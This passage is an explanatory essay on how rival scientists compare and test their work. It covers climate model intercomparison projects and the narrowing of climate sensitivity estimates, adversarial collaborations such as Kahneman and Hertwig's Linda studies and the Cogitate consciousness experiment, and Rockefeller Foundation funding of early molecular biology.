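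Suppose that, ignoring clouds, two models each let an extra 2 W/m² escape per degree of warming. If clouds in the first model have no net effect as the world warms, its sensitivity is 3.9/2, or about 2 °C. If clouds in the second change so that the planet keeps an extra 0.9 W/m² per degree, the net escape falls to 1.1 W/m² per degree and the sensitivity rises to 3.5 °C. A researcher who saw only the final temperatures could not tell whether the difference came from clouds, water vapour or ice.

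FANGIO traced the disagreement between models largely to cloud feedback, but it did not identify which parts of each model needed fixing. Cess and co-authors emphasised that cloud feedback results from all the interacting processes in a model. A model's clouds may be wrong because of its cloud rule, but also because its winds carry too little moisture or its storms rain too soon.

### Ten years of the same sea

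The Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP), which began in 1990, made comparison routine. Under the plan set out in *AMIP* (Gates, 1992), every group simulated 1979 to 1988 using observed monthly sea temperatures and sea ice. The organisers also prescribed the strength of sunlight and the amount of carbon dioxide. The groups chose the rest, including soil, vegetation, the height of mountains and even the exact value of gravity. All of them reported monthly averages of the same variables.

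Prescribing the sea temperatures meant that modelers could not blame poor results on errors in a simulated ocean. It also let them compare the results with real weather records, including those from the strong El Niño of 1982–83, when the tropical Pacific was unusually warm.

Groups had good reason to join because they could keep their own models and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California offered them computer time. According to Durack and colleagues, this was many groups' first chance to simulate more than a single year. By 1995, 31 groups had taken part, which was almost the whole field.

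AMIP could not be used to forecast climate change, because that requires an ocean that can warm. CMIP followed in the mid-1990s and compared models that join an atmosphere to a simulated ocean. *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)* (Meehl, Boer and colleagues, 2000) reports that the first phase collected results from 21 models, virtually all that existed. In the second, 17 of them simulated carbon dioxide rising by 1% a year, which doubles it in about 70 years.

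When ocean and atmosphere models are coupled, small errors in the heat passing between air and sea build up, and the simulated climate can drift even when nothing is supposed to be changing it. About half of the groups corrected this by artificially adding or removing heat or fresh water at the sea surface. Critics could reasonably question the forecasts of models corrected this way. CMIP included models with and without the correction, so researchers could compare them, and Meehl and colleagues found that it had no major effect on how the models responded to carbon dioxide. Better ocean and atmosphere models later made the correction unnecessary for most groups.

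CMIP also changed who could examine the results. Before these projects, the people who built a model and their close collaborators usually did the analysis. In AMIP, outsiders could propose a study, but the organisers asked each group whether it would release its data. CMIP's third phase, in the mid-2000s, opened all its data, more than 30 terabytes, to any researcher. The groups had agreed on file formats, units and variable names, so someone studying rainfall in India could load the output of 20 models with one program.

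The groups had agreed on experiments, data and access, but not on how to score the models. Nobody used the results to choose a winner, and no group had to close. The number of models grew, officially to more than 100 in the sixth phase, though many were versions of one another.

Regular comparison did not remove all the errors it revealed. *Fresh Eyes on CMIP Model Biases*, a July 2026 review by Brown, Bischof and colleagues, finds that many errors are smaller in newer models but others have persisted across model generations. For example, simulated seas around Antarctica are still often too warm, which researchers attribute partly to clouds and partly to ocean currents.

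### Can anyone find the faulty part?

The philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued in 2010 that such errors persist because modellers cannot attribute them to single components. *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project* (Touzé-Peiffer, Barberousse and Le Treut, 2020) summarises the argument and disputes part of it.

Groups build a climate model from modules for clouds, radiation, the ocean and so on, often written by different people. The modules interact so much that a result depends on all of them at once, which makes the bad ones hard to identify by testing each separately. This is a severe form of Duhem's problem. Suppose one module makes clouds too bright and another makes sea ice too dark. The two errors may cancel, so the model absorbs the right amount of sunlight overall. A group that corrects only the clouds will then get a worse match with observations, and may wrongly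 conclude that the old cloud module was better.

The organisers of the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project and similar projects had hoped to explain why models succeeded or failed, but found this very difficult. Lenhard and Winsberg concluded from this that models were unlikely to converge in the foreseeable future, and that policymakers should accept a variety of forecasts instead of waiting for agreement.

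Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues reply that a climate model is more than its code and one set of results. The people who work on it can change a number and run it again, simplify it, or compare one module with a much finer simulation. Over the years, they learn what the model does and why. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues attribute the difficulty more to how CMIP's users treat the models than to the models themselves.

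They support this with a survey of 280 papers that used results from CMIP's fifth phase, published between 2012 and 2018 in six climate journals. Of these, 125 explored future climate, 86 compared models with observations and 98 tried to interpret the models' behaviour (some did more than one). None of the 98 examined the parameterisations in detail. One paper, for example, tried to explain why forecasts of tropical rainfall differ by looking for correlations between rainfall, sea temperatures and other results, but did not examine the rules by which each model produces rain.

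The survey is less damning than it first appears, because Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues left out papers that used only one or two models, which are the most likely to examine how the models work. They sorted the rest by title and abstract, and admit that the sorting was partly subjective. The result is still plausible, because few people have time to learn how 20 models work, and open data let many publish without learning how any of them worked.

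Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues are right that a team can often trace an error in its own model, but that doesn't show whether the same error in other teams' models has the same cause. The comparison of radiation codes is the clearest exception to Lenhard and Winsberg's argument, and it examined a component that modellers could test outside the model.

### What agreement between models is worth

People naturally feel more confident that a region will get less rain when 20 models forecast it than when only one does. How much more confident they should be depends on whether the models could all be wrong for the same reason.

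Suppose each of 20 models typically misses the true warming by 1 °C. If their errors are independent, the average of all 20 will typically miss by 1/√20, or about 0.2 °C. If the 20 are four independent families of five near-copies, the average will typically miss by about 1/√4, or 0.5 °C. If all 20 share a mistake that makes each 1 °C too warm, the average will also be 1 °C too warm.

Real models are somewhere between these cases. Groups borrow code and ideas from one another, and the successful radiation code is now part of many models. Models also share errors. In an early comparison of 14 atmospheric models, all of them made the lower air in the tropics too cold.

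Tuning is another reason for caution. Modellers adjust poorly known numbers until the model matches important observations, such as the balance between the sunlight the Earth absorbs and the heat it loses. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues note that a group can correct this balance by changing how fast ice crystals fall. The model may then match the observed balance while misrepresenting the processes behind it. If several groups tune to the same observations, their agreement with those observations, and with one another, is partly a result of the tuning.

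Finally, groups enter CMIP voluntarily. Nobody chose the models to cover the full range of what might happen, and groups may be reluctant to submit one that looks odd. One study of the Indian monsoon used CMIP models to forecast summer warming of about 4.0 ± 1.3 °C by the end of the century if emissions stayed high. All the models stayed below 6 °C, but a model nobody built might have exceeded it, so the study doesn't rule out that much warming. Some scientists therefore treat the spread between models as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty, without knowing how far the true uncertainty exceeds it.

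Researchers can give less weight to near-copies and to models that match observations badly, but it is hard to tell which models are near-copies. *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two models from CMIP's sixth phase, the American CESM2 and the Norwegian NorESM2-LM. Their atmospheres are very similar, yet CESM2 has a climate sensitivity of 5.2 °C and NorESM2-LM has one of 2.5 °C. Quality is just as hard to judge, because the more measures a researcher includes, the less the models differ in overall performance and the more arbitrary the weights become.

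Agreement among models is still some evidence when there is an independent reason to expect it. Models consistently project that warmer air will hold more water vapour, and laboratory physics and satellite measurements support this. Much of the support for that projection comes from the physics and the measurements. Scientists also relied heavily on evidence other than model agreement when they finally narrowed the range for climate sensitivity.

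### How the range for sensitivity narrowed

In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The panel relied largely on models from two groups, one showing about 2 °C of warming and the other about 4 °C, and widened that range by half a degree at each end. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, still gave 1.5 to 4.5 °C as the likely range in 2013, although modellers by then had much faster computers and had completed several rounds of intercomparison.

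The range finally narrowed when researchers relied less on the models' own sensitivities. In 2020 Steven Sherwood and colleagues combined evidence on individual feedbacks, such as how particular kinds of cloud respond to warming, with evidence from the warming since the nineteenth century and the climates of the distant past. They used Bayesian methods to assess how well each possible sensitivity fitted all the evidence, and found a two-in-three chance that the true value lay between 2.6 and 3.9 °C.

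Each kind of evidence is weak on its own, but their weaknesses differ. The warming since the nineteenth century makes a very low sensitivity hard to believe. It is less useful against a high one, because pollution has offset some of the warming by reflecting sunlight, and nobody knows exactly how much. The last ice age provides evidence against a high sensitivity, because if the climate were extremely sensitive, the world should have been even colder than the geological evidence indicates. An error in the estimate of modern pollution would not affect the ice-age temperatures, so the two kinds of evidence are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason.

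The kinds of evidence are not completely independent, since researchers also use models to interpret old climates and cloud observations. But combining them is much better than counting how many models agree. In 2021 the IPCC gave a likely range for climate sensitivity of 2.5 to 4.0 °C, half as wide as Charney's, with a best estimate of 3 °C. The range corresponds to a λ of about 1.0 to 1.6 W/m² per degree.

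Meanwhile the range of the models' sensitivities had widened, from about 2.1 to 4.7 °C in CMIP's fifth phase to about 1.8 to 5.6 °C in the sixth. Some of the most sensitive models also simulated more warming in recent decades than people had observed. If the IPCC had simply averaged all the models, as it had largely done before, its forecasts would have been too warm.

The IPCC kept these models but stopped treating every model's global temperature as equally credible. It based its main temperature forecasts on a combination of models, observed warming and the new range for sensitivity. It also used emulators, simple programs that imitate the large models and can run thousands of times. Researchers can still use a model that warms too much to study what happens at 2 °C of warming, without relying on the model's date for reaching that level.

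Excluding the models that warm too fast would have lost useful information. Dunne and colleagues cite work showing that many of them do very well on other measures. Such a model may, for example, be among the best at simulating rainfall.

The dispute over sensitivity has therefore been partly resolved, though not in favour of any one group's model. The evidence that narrowed the range doesn't show which cloud parameterisation is right, and a model may have a sensitivity of 3 °C only because its errors cancel.

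### Research project or public service?

CMIP's success with the IPCC also made it the main source of the regular forecasts that governments, engineers and insurers now want. Bjorn Stevens, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg who helped design CMIP's sixth phase, argued in 2024 that it had taken on too much of this work. The institute's *Coordinating climate modeling to stimulate climate science* summarises his argument and estimates the scale of the activity at $3 billion. Stevens thinks that researchers are a poor substitute for a proper forecasting service, and that running one leaves them too little freedom to try new ideas. He proposes a separate organisation for routine forecasts so that CMIP could return to research.

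Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues had made a related complaint. Every few years, each centre felt it had to have its newest and most complicated model ready for CMIP, at the expense of simpler models that might explain more. The fifth phase needed so much computing that it blocked other research. The researchers grant that CMIP made research more efficient, since each laboratory no longer had to design its own experiments and formats, but they doubt that it directed research effort to the right things.

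The organisers had already tried to loosen the connection to the IPCC. In the sixth phase they removed emissions forecasts from the compulsory experiments, because these are useful to governments but do little to explain how the climate works. They also endorsed 22 comparison projects on specific scientific questions. This let researchers pursue their own interests, but each centre was asked to run many more experiments and rushed to finish as many as possible in time for the IPCC.

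Dunne and colleagues, who designed the seventh phase, accept much of the criticism. They reply to Stevens that no centre, country or international body yet has the models and equipment to run a permanent service. Until one does, CMIP has to do both jobs, and they have tried to separate the two within the project.

Every group that joins CMIP7 must run a small set of standard experiments, including a simulation of the climate since 1850 and one in which carbon dioxide suddenly quadruples. The organisers now recommend running the quadrupling experiment for 300 years instead of 150, because the ocean warms slowly and a short run gives a poorer estimate of climate sensitivity. New compulsory runs hold the sea surface temperature fixed to measure each model's radiative forcing (F), the initial change in the planet's energy balance. Researchers can then tell whether two models differ in forcing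 or in the feedbacks (λ) that amplify or dampen warming.

A second, optional set, the Assessment Fast Track, contains the experiments that the next IPCC report is most likely to need. Other comparison projects can use CMIP's formats and data but set their own timetables. The organisers considered inviting only selected models, to save computing and avoid models that were nearly copies of each other. They decided against it because nobody can know how a new model will behave before running it.

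This addresses the overload better than it addresses Stevens's main objection. A centre that skips the Fast Track risks being absent from the next IPCC report, so many centres may not feel free to refuse. The same people and computers will also still do both jobs.

CMIP7 also has a Rapid Evaluation Framework, which automatically compares each new model with observations. The organisers surveyed climate researchers to help choose what it should measure, and 47 replied. Brown and colleagues list the 29 resulting priorities, from sea ice and soil carbon to climate sensitivity. Modellers can now see how their model compares on each priority soon after they submit it, though they may still disagree about which priorities matter most.

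## Adversarial collaboration: rivals design the test together

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and fix their predictions before anyone has seen the data. Each side has to say beforehand which result would count against its own view. The centres that join CMIP agree on experiments and file formats, but they don't have to say this about their models.

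The four fields made little use of adversarial collaboration. The four teams of statisticians who analysed the same two datasets came fairly close, but they didn't have to predict anything. Most of the evidence on how well the method works therefore comes from psychology and consciousness research.

### The procedure

Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who gave adversarial collaboration its name, disliked the usual alternative, in which one side publishes a criticism, the other replies, and the critic replies to the reply. Kahneman wrote in 2003 that "doing angry science is a demeaning experience". Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, suggested a protocol based on one of Kahneman's and on their own mishaps. With some additions from later projects, it goes roughly like this:

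1. The rivals state their disagreement in terms that both accept.
2. They look for an experiment with possible results that each side would count against itself.
3. They appoint a neutral arbiter to settle arguments along the way.
4. They write down their predictions, how they will analyse the data, and what they would conclude from an unwelcome result.
5. The arbiter, or another neutral team, runs the study.
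6. Everyone publishes one paper, with separate comments if they still disagree.

The written record matters because people who dislike a result tend to find flaws in the experiment that they hadn't noticed before. Mellers and colleagues expected this, and advised both sides to accept in advance that the first study would be inconclusive and to let each side propose one more study. They also wanted the arbiter to control the data and to be free to publish with only one side if the other refused to cooperate.

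Many psychologists now preregister their studies by publishing their predictions and planned analysis before collecting data. This prevents some of the same tricks, but a team working alone can still preregister a test that its own theory is unlikely to fail. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) similarly argues that large experiments that vary many conditions at once may measure the important things badly if nobody with a competing view helps to design them.

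### When the instructions explained the conflict

Mellers and colleagues presented their method as new. Four months later, an *Erratum* (2001) acknowledged that the psychologist Edwin Locke had told them it wasn't. In 1988 Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Locke had used much the same procedure to find out whether people try harder to reach a goal if they helped to set it. People did in Erez's experiments, but in Latham's it made little difference whether they had helped to set the goal or a supervisor had assigned it.

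SIOP's retrospective on the study, *It Was Science at Its Best*, describes how Latham and Erez went through each other's work with Locke as mediator and listed every difference that might matter. Erez had worked in Israel and Latham in North America. Erez's participants discussed their goals in groups of five or six, while Latham's dealt with one supervisor or experimenter. They also found a difference that their published papers had left out. Latham had thanked people for taking part and told them that the goal was difficult but attainable, while Erez had told people only what score to reach and how long they had.

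They designed four experiments, which assistants ran at the University of Washington and the University of Maryland. The conflict came mainly from differences in the instructions. An assigned goal worked as well as a jointly chosen one if the experimenter presented it in Latham's friendlier way. Four other details of procedure, such as how hard the goal was, also contributed, but the difference between countries explained little.

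This nearly resolved the dispute, although the three still wrote separate comments and disagreed on some points. This kind of dispute was also easy to resolve, because Latham and Erez had used the same name for different treatments, much as early phage workers had compared results from different viruses. Once they noticed the difference, neither had to give up much. SIOP's account adds that the participants must not dislike each other, so the method would not have suited Fisher and Neyman.

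### When both sides kept their theories

Kahneman's dispute with the psychologist Ralph Hertwig was about Linda, a fictional 31-year-old woman who is outspoken, studied philosophy and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Most people say Linda is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Amos Tversky thought people were judging by resemblance, since Linda sounds more like a typical feminist bank teller than a typical bank teller.

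Hertwig suspected that the word "and" was causing the error. Someone who says they invited friends and colleagues to a party means everyone in either group, and people who estimate the number of "bank tellers and active feminists" may likewise be adding the two groups together. In Munich, Hertwig had asked groups of 30 students about 1,000 women like Linda. On average they estimated that 132 were bank tellers and 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists". But they estimated only 125 when the wording was "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", so the error disappeared.

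Kahneman objected that "who are" practically gave away the answer. He and Hertwig compromised on "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". Hertwig predicted that people would answer sensibly, and Kahneman predicted that they would still make the error. Barbara Mellers arbitrated and collected the data. Each student estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fell into just one of the categories, so the error would show up as a higher average estimate for feminist bank tellers than for bank tellers.

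| Experiment | Students per group | Other categories to estimate | Bank tellers | "and" | "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, designed jointly | about 108 | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2, proposed by Hertwig | about 96 | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 3, proposed by Kahneman | about 40 | Five, ranked first | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

In the joint experiment, students made the error with "and are", as Kahneman had predicted, and also with "who are", which neither side had expected. But a parallel story, about a bohemian named James, produced no error with any wording. Hertwig thought the extra category, high school teachers in Linda's case, might be interfering, and proposed leaving it out. Without it, the error disappeared for "and are" but remained for "and", as Hertwig's theory implied. Kahneman then proposed adding several categories, and students made the error again.

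So each side's proposed experiment gave the result that side wanted. Kahneman concluded that comparing categories encourages people to judge by resemblance, while a single question makes them think more carefully. Hertwig pointed out that the extra categories had lowered the estimate for bank tellers from 21.4 to 14.3 but hardly changed the estimate for "and are". On that view, an experimenter could make the error appear or disappear by choosing what else to ask about.

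Hertwig conceded that the ambiguity of "and" was only one factor, and Kahneman conceded that people do not always judge by resemblance. They also found that a seemingly irrelevant question about teachers could change the answer, which none of the three had foreseen. But by their own account, they still disagreed at the end.

In 2021, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the study with 1,032 people (*Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*). They found the error with Linda and no support for the idea that the word "and" caused it, which favours Kahneman. They did not find the error with James, so it may depend on the story more than Kahneman's explanation suggests.

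### When the rivals agreed and others objected

In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that people with higher incomes were happier, but only up to about $75,000 a year. They used more than 450,000 responses to a survey that asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person had felt a lot of enjoyment the day before. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that happiness kept rising well beyond that income. He had prompted 33,391 employed American adults on their phones, usually three times a day, to rate how they felt at that moment on a continuous scale.

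Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, looked for Kahneman's plateau in Killingsworth's existing data, guessing that it might exist only among unhappy people. After adjusting for inflation, they expected the plateau to begin at about $100,000. For people at the 15th percentile of happiness, happiness rose more than five times as steeply with income below $100,000 as above it, and the slope above it was indistinguishable from zero. For people in the middle, happiness rose steadily throughout. Among the happiest 30%, it rose faster above $100,000.

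They also explained why the original studies had differed. Kahneman and Deaton's questions were too easy to say yes to. At high incomes, people's average score on the positive questions was 89% of the maximum, so the survey couldn't distinguish fairly happy people from very happy ones. Killingsworth and colleagues compared this with a memory test that almost every healthy person passes, which can detect dementia but can't rank everyone else. Killingsworth had looked only at averages, so he missed the plateau among the least happy people.

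The paper's subtitle calls the conflict resolved, but Deaton did not take part, and the paper warns readers not to assume that he agrees. The effects are also small. Median happiness differed by only about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000.

Outsiders soon found problems. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, noted that the three had assumed a threshold at $100,000 and fitted a separate line on each side, without requiring the lines to meet. Their result for the least happy therefore included an implausible jump in happiness at $100,000. When Arslan estimated the shape of the curve from the data, a straight line fit about as well as a bent one.

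In *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers’ conclusions*, Rohrer and Wenz (2024) doubted that the study could show how money affects unhappy people. The least happy 15% of people who earn $200,000 are different people from the least happy 15% of those who earn $50,000. If a raise ended the unhappiness of everyone whose troubles were financial, they would leave the bottom group, and those still in it would be people whom money could never have helped. A researcher comparing the bottom groups could then wrongly conclude that money stops helping.

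These objections don't show that Killingsworth and Kahneman were wrong about each other's studies. But adversarial collaborators are better at finding each other's mistakes than the ones they share. In this case, both men wanted a reconciliation and their arbiter was friendly to both, so nobody involved had much reason to attack the compromise.

### Two theories of consciousness

The largest adversarial collaboration so far concerned how the brain produces conscious experience. The field has many rival theories. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* mentions a 2022 review of 22 theories based on the biology of the brain and a broader 2024 count of more than 200.

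Global neuronal workspace theory, which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene did much to develop, holds that a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is especially important for this. Integrated information theory, which began with the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, holds that consciousness is the ability of a network to influence itself as a whole. Its supporters think the right kind of network is mostly at the back of the brain.

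Dehaene, Tononi and Christof Koch, another supporter of integrated information theory, were among the co-authors of the plan, which Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published as *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Researchers committed to neither theory, known as the Cogitate Consortium, collected and analysed the data. Participants looked at faces, objects, letters and made-up letters for half a second, one second or one and a half seconds. The rivals agreed on three predictions:

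| Question | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold information about what a person sees? | Mostly at the back, and the front should add nothing | At the front too |
| What happens while an image stays on the screen? | Activity at the back continues | A burst of activity at the front when the image appears, and another when it disappears |
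| Which areas act in step? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | The front and the visual areas, briefly |

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*) reports the results. The researchers tested 256 people. They scanned 120 with MRI, which shows fairly precisely where brain activity occurs, and recorded the brain's magnetic fields in another 102, which shows when it occurs. The other 34 were epilepsy patients, and the researchers recorded their brain activity through electrodes already implanted for medical reasons. Using three methods made it harder for supporters of either theory to blame a failure on the equipment. For the first two groups, the researchers used a third of the data to choose their analysis methods and the rest for the test.

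A computer using recordings from electrodes at the back was more than 95% accurate at identifying whether someone was looking at a face or an object. Its accuracy with recordings from the front was about 70%, where guessing would give 50%. But the recordings from the front contained little or no information about which way a face was turned, although the participants could plainly see it, and this was a problem for the workspace theory.

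The missing second burst was a bigger problem for the workspace theory. When an image vanishes, a person becomes conscious of a blank screen, so the workspace should update, producing a second burst of activity. The planned analysis found no such pattern at any of 655 electrodes at the front of the brain. It did find the pattern at a few electrodes in visual areas, so the method could detect it.

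Integrated information theory did better on this question, though only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back stayed active for as long as the image was visible. It passed partly because the agreed criteria were lenient, requiring lasting information about only one feature of the image. It failed on the third prediction because activity in areas at the back did not stay synchronized. The workspace theory also failed on this prediction by the agreed measure, but a second measure, which the researchers had not planned as the main test, showed brief links between the front and the visual areas.

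### How the two sides responded

Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. Supporters of integrated information theory thought the results confirmed two of their three predictions. On the third, they pointed out that only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 at the front of the brain. They also complained that the analysis had departed from the agreed rules for choosing electrodes, and suggested that the areas might synchronize at a lower frequency than they had predicted. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a paper from October 2026, notes that supporters of the workspace theory published their own reading of the same data.

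The complaint about the electrodes is reasonable, and Ferrante and colleagues mention the same limitation. The suggestion about frequency changes the prediction after it failed. It may be right, but it is an example of Duhem's problem, which Ferrante and colleagues had anticipated. They could not directly test the mathematical core of either theory, only claims about where and when the brain does certain things. They warned that a theorist could give up such a claim and keep the core.

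Koch, one of the principals, did concede a bet he had made in 1998. He had wagered the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that someone would find the brain activity responsible for consciousness within 25 years. Koch admitted defeat in June 2023, when the consortium first presented its results in public, and Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* links the concession to those results. The bet was about the state of the field, so losing it did not require him to abandon integrated information theory.

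In September 2023, 124 researchers outside the collaboration signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. They thought news coverage had exaggerated the theory's standing, and argued that the experiment had tested predictions only loosely connected to its central claims. Those claims seem to imply that some very simple or inactive systems could be conscious, which the signatories considered untestable. Others in the field thought the label was unfair and damaging. In 2025 *Nature Neuroscience* published a revised version of the complaint with replies.

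The letter went too far in calling the theory pseudoscience, because committing to a prediction that then fails is more like science than pseudoscience. Its point about the central claims is stronger, and Ferrante and colleagues largely concede it. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* adds that some rival theories make the same predictions about the front or the back of the brain, so even a clear success would not have singled out one theory.

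Testing has continued. Ferrante and colleagues noted that they had no recordings from single neurons, which researchers can obtain more easily in animals. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, February 2026) sets out a plan for testing both theories in monkeys and mice. Its co-authors include Tononi, Koch and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory. Cogitate also designed a second experiment with the rivals and has released data that anyone can reanalyse, including the magnetic recordings described in *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception*.

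### A panel of critics is something else

In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published a report on how greenhouse gases affect the American climate. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had chosen its five authors, all known for criticizing mainstream climate science: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. They concluded that warming from carbon dioxide would probably do less economic damage than commonly believed. The Environmental Protection Agency cited their report when it proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health.

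The panel skipped nearly every step of an adversarial collaboration, though someone might defend it as a useful challenge to a field whose members mostly agree. The panel and its opponents did not agree on what the dispute was about, neither side named a result that would count against its position, and there was no neutral arbiter. Mainstream researchers could respond only after publication, in a public comment period.

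More than 85 scientists accused the report of using evidence selectively and misrepresenting the research it cited, in a review of over 400 pages that the climate scientists Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp coordinated. In September the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in its own assessment that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases was beyond scientific dispute. Two environmental groups sued, partly because federal law requires advisory committees to be balanced and to work in the open. The department dissolved the panel, and in January 2026 a judge ruled that the department had broken that law.

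The exchange produced little new knowledge for its length. Climate models do disagree widely about the warming from doubled carbon dioxide, as the panel complained, but the IPCC had already stopped relying on the raw spread of the models in 2021. A mainstream co-author would have raised this before publication, and the panel would have had to say what was wrong with the IPCC's newer estimate. The two sides could also have agreed on which temperatures over the next ten years would count against each side.

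Adversarial collaboration needs two sides that each think the other is worth arguing with, so it would not have suited everyone involved. A government that wants support for a policy has little reason to let opponents help design the test. The mainstream scientists might also have refused, for fear of making a small minority look like half the field.

### Who changes their mind?

Adversarial collaboration is good at making researchers spell out their methods and predictions. Erez and Latham found that they had been giving different instructions. Hertwig and Kahneman discovered that their theories did not cover the effect of an extra question. The consciousness theorists had to specify times, places and frequencies, which readers can now compare with what they say afterwards.

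Adversarial collaboration is much worse at changing the participants' minds. Kahneman described an early example in a lecture, *Adversarial Collaboration*. About 40 years earlier, he and the psychologist Anne Treisman, who were married, had designed many experiments on visual perception together. Most of the experiments worked, but the two still disagreed. In the later cases, the participants mostly conceded points about procedure or measurement. Kahneman could admit that a survey measured unhappiness better than happiness without giving up a theory that had taken decades to build.

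A common reply is that joint studies were always meant to persuade onlookers, not the principals. American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* (2025) quotes the physicist Max Planck, who said that a new truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. If Planck was right, a joint study could still persuade students and people in neighbouring fields, who have less to lose by changing their minds.

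This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Neither Ferrante and colleagues nor Killingsworth and colleagues polled uninvolved researchers before and after their studies, which would be the obvious way to check. The bystanders who spoke up were often unpersuaded. Arslan, Rohrer and Wenz rejected much of the agreement on income, and the 124 signatories thought less of the consciousness experiment than its participants did. But people who write letters to journals are not typical, and a reader who quietly changed their mind would have left no record.

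Outsiders had specific data and predictions to argue about. Arslan could reanalyse the income data because Killingsworth had released a version of it, and anyone who doubts the workspace theory can cite its supporters' failed prediction of a second burst. Forecasters who disagree about the risk from AI have tried a similar approach, but they agree much less on what observation would settle the dispute.

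## What funders paid for and how much variety they kept

The main sponsors of the phage work, the climate comparisons and the simulated air traffic controllers did not set out to settle disputes, but their funding terms affected whether rival groups compared their work and how many rival groups there were.

### Paying for people and instruments

In the 1920s the Rockefeller charities mostly gave universities money for buildings and endowments. Kohler explains in *The Management of Science* that the trustees feared being accused of dictating research. Paying for a building avoided that risk because the university decided how to use it. One Rockefeller board spent $12.2 million on the natural sciences in the United States but earmarked only 1.1% for research. Nine institutions received 98% of the money.

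This changed after Warren Weaver, a mathematical physicist, became the Rockefeller Foundation's director for natural sciences in 1932. He had about $2 million a year for all of science, too little to make much difference if spread across every field. Weaver proposed to concentrate on studying living things with the tools of physics and chemistry, and in 1938 he named this work molecular biology. He chose the fields first and then looked for the best people and institutions in them.

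According to Weaver's retirement essay in the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report, 1958*, the foundation appropriated $88.3 million for his programme from 1932 to 1959. Experimental biology accounted for $48.9 million of this, and the programme also came to include agriculture and a search for new viruses. Of the full $88.3 million, 62.5% supported research in universities and other laboratories, 13.5% paid for fellowships and other training, and less than 8% went to buildings and endowments combined.

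Some of the research money bought new instruments, such as ultracentrifuges, that few biology departments could afford. The fellowships helped people who did not fit into an existing department. Kay's *Molecules, Cells, and Life* quotes Weaver's 1938 complaint that biophysics was still "an orphan subject", which able young physicists hesitated to enter because they had little chance of a permanent job. Delbrück, who came to Caltech on a Rockefeller fellowship, was one of those who entered it anyway.

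In return, a scientist had to interest Weaver or one of his officers in a project. Grantees did not have to work on a common problem or report their results in a common form. The phage workers themselves agreed to study seven phages, and the foundation did not stop anyone from studying dormant phages instead. Its money brought people from different schools into contact but did little to make them test their ideas against one another.

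After the Second World War, federal agencies began spending far more on biology, and the Rockefeller Foundation cut back parts of its programme in the United States. Abir-Am (2010), in *The Rockefeller Foundation and the Post-WW2 Transnational Ecology of Science Policy*, argues that the foundation failed to adapt to the new conditions and eventually gave up its role in international science policy. Molecular biology did not suffer much, because other sponsors had taken over.

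### How far did Weaver steer biology?

Historians disagree about how much difference the money made. Kay (1993), in *The Molecular Vision of Life*, argues that molecular biology resulted from systematic efforts by leading scientists and their sponsors to direct research towards their existing vision of science and society. Kay connects this vision with "social control", the hope that a science of human beings would help to manage their behaviour. In Caltech's *Letters*, a Caltech biologist who had reviewed the book for the institute's magazine mocked the idea that the biologists had all been thirsting for social control, and replied that scientists don't think that way.

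That objection is reasonable against a claim about scientists' motives, but a foundation can steer people who don't share its aims by choosing which projects to fund.

In 1982, Pnina Abir-Am questioned the Rockefeller Foundation's importance. According to García Deister's *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (2011), she accepted that the foundation's money sped up the use of physical techniques in biology, and called this a colonisation of biology by physics. But she argued that the foundation's contribution to molecular biology as a new discipline was more apparent than real. The discipline took shape in the 1960s, when governments were paying for most of the research. Four historians published replies.

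Kay and Abir-Am are partly talking about different things. The foundation could have strongly influenced which instruments biologists used in 1940 but had little effect on how they organised their departments in 1965. Weaver's accounts don't settle the matter either. They list only $3.3 million under biology and physics, which looks small if physics was colonising biology, but Weaver admitted that someone else might have sorted the grants differently. A biochemistry grant, for example, could easily have paid for a physicist's machine.

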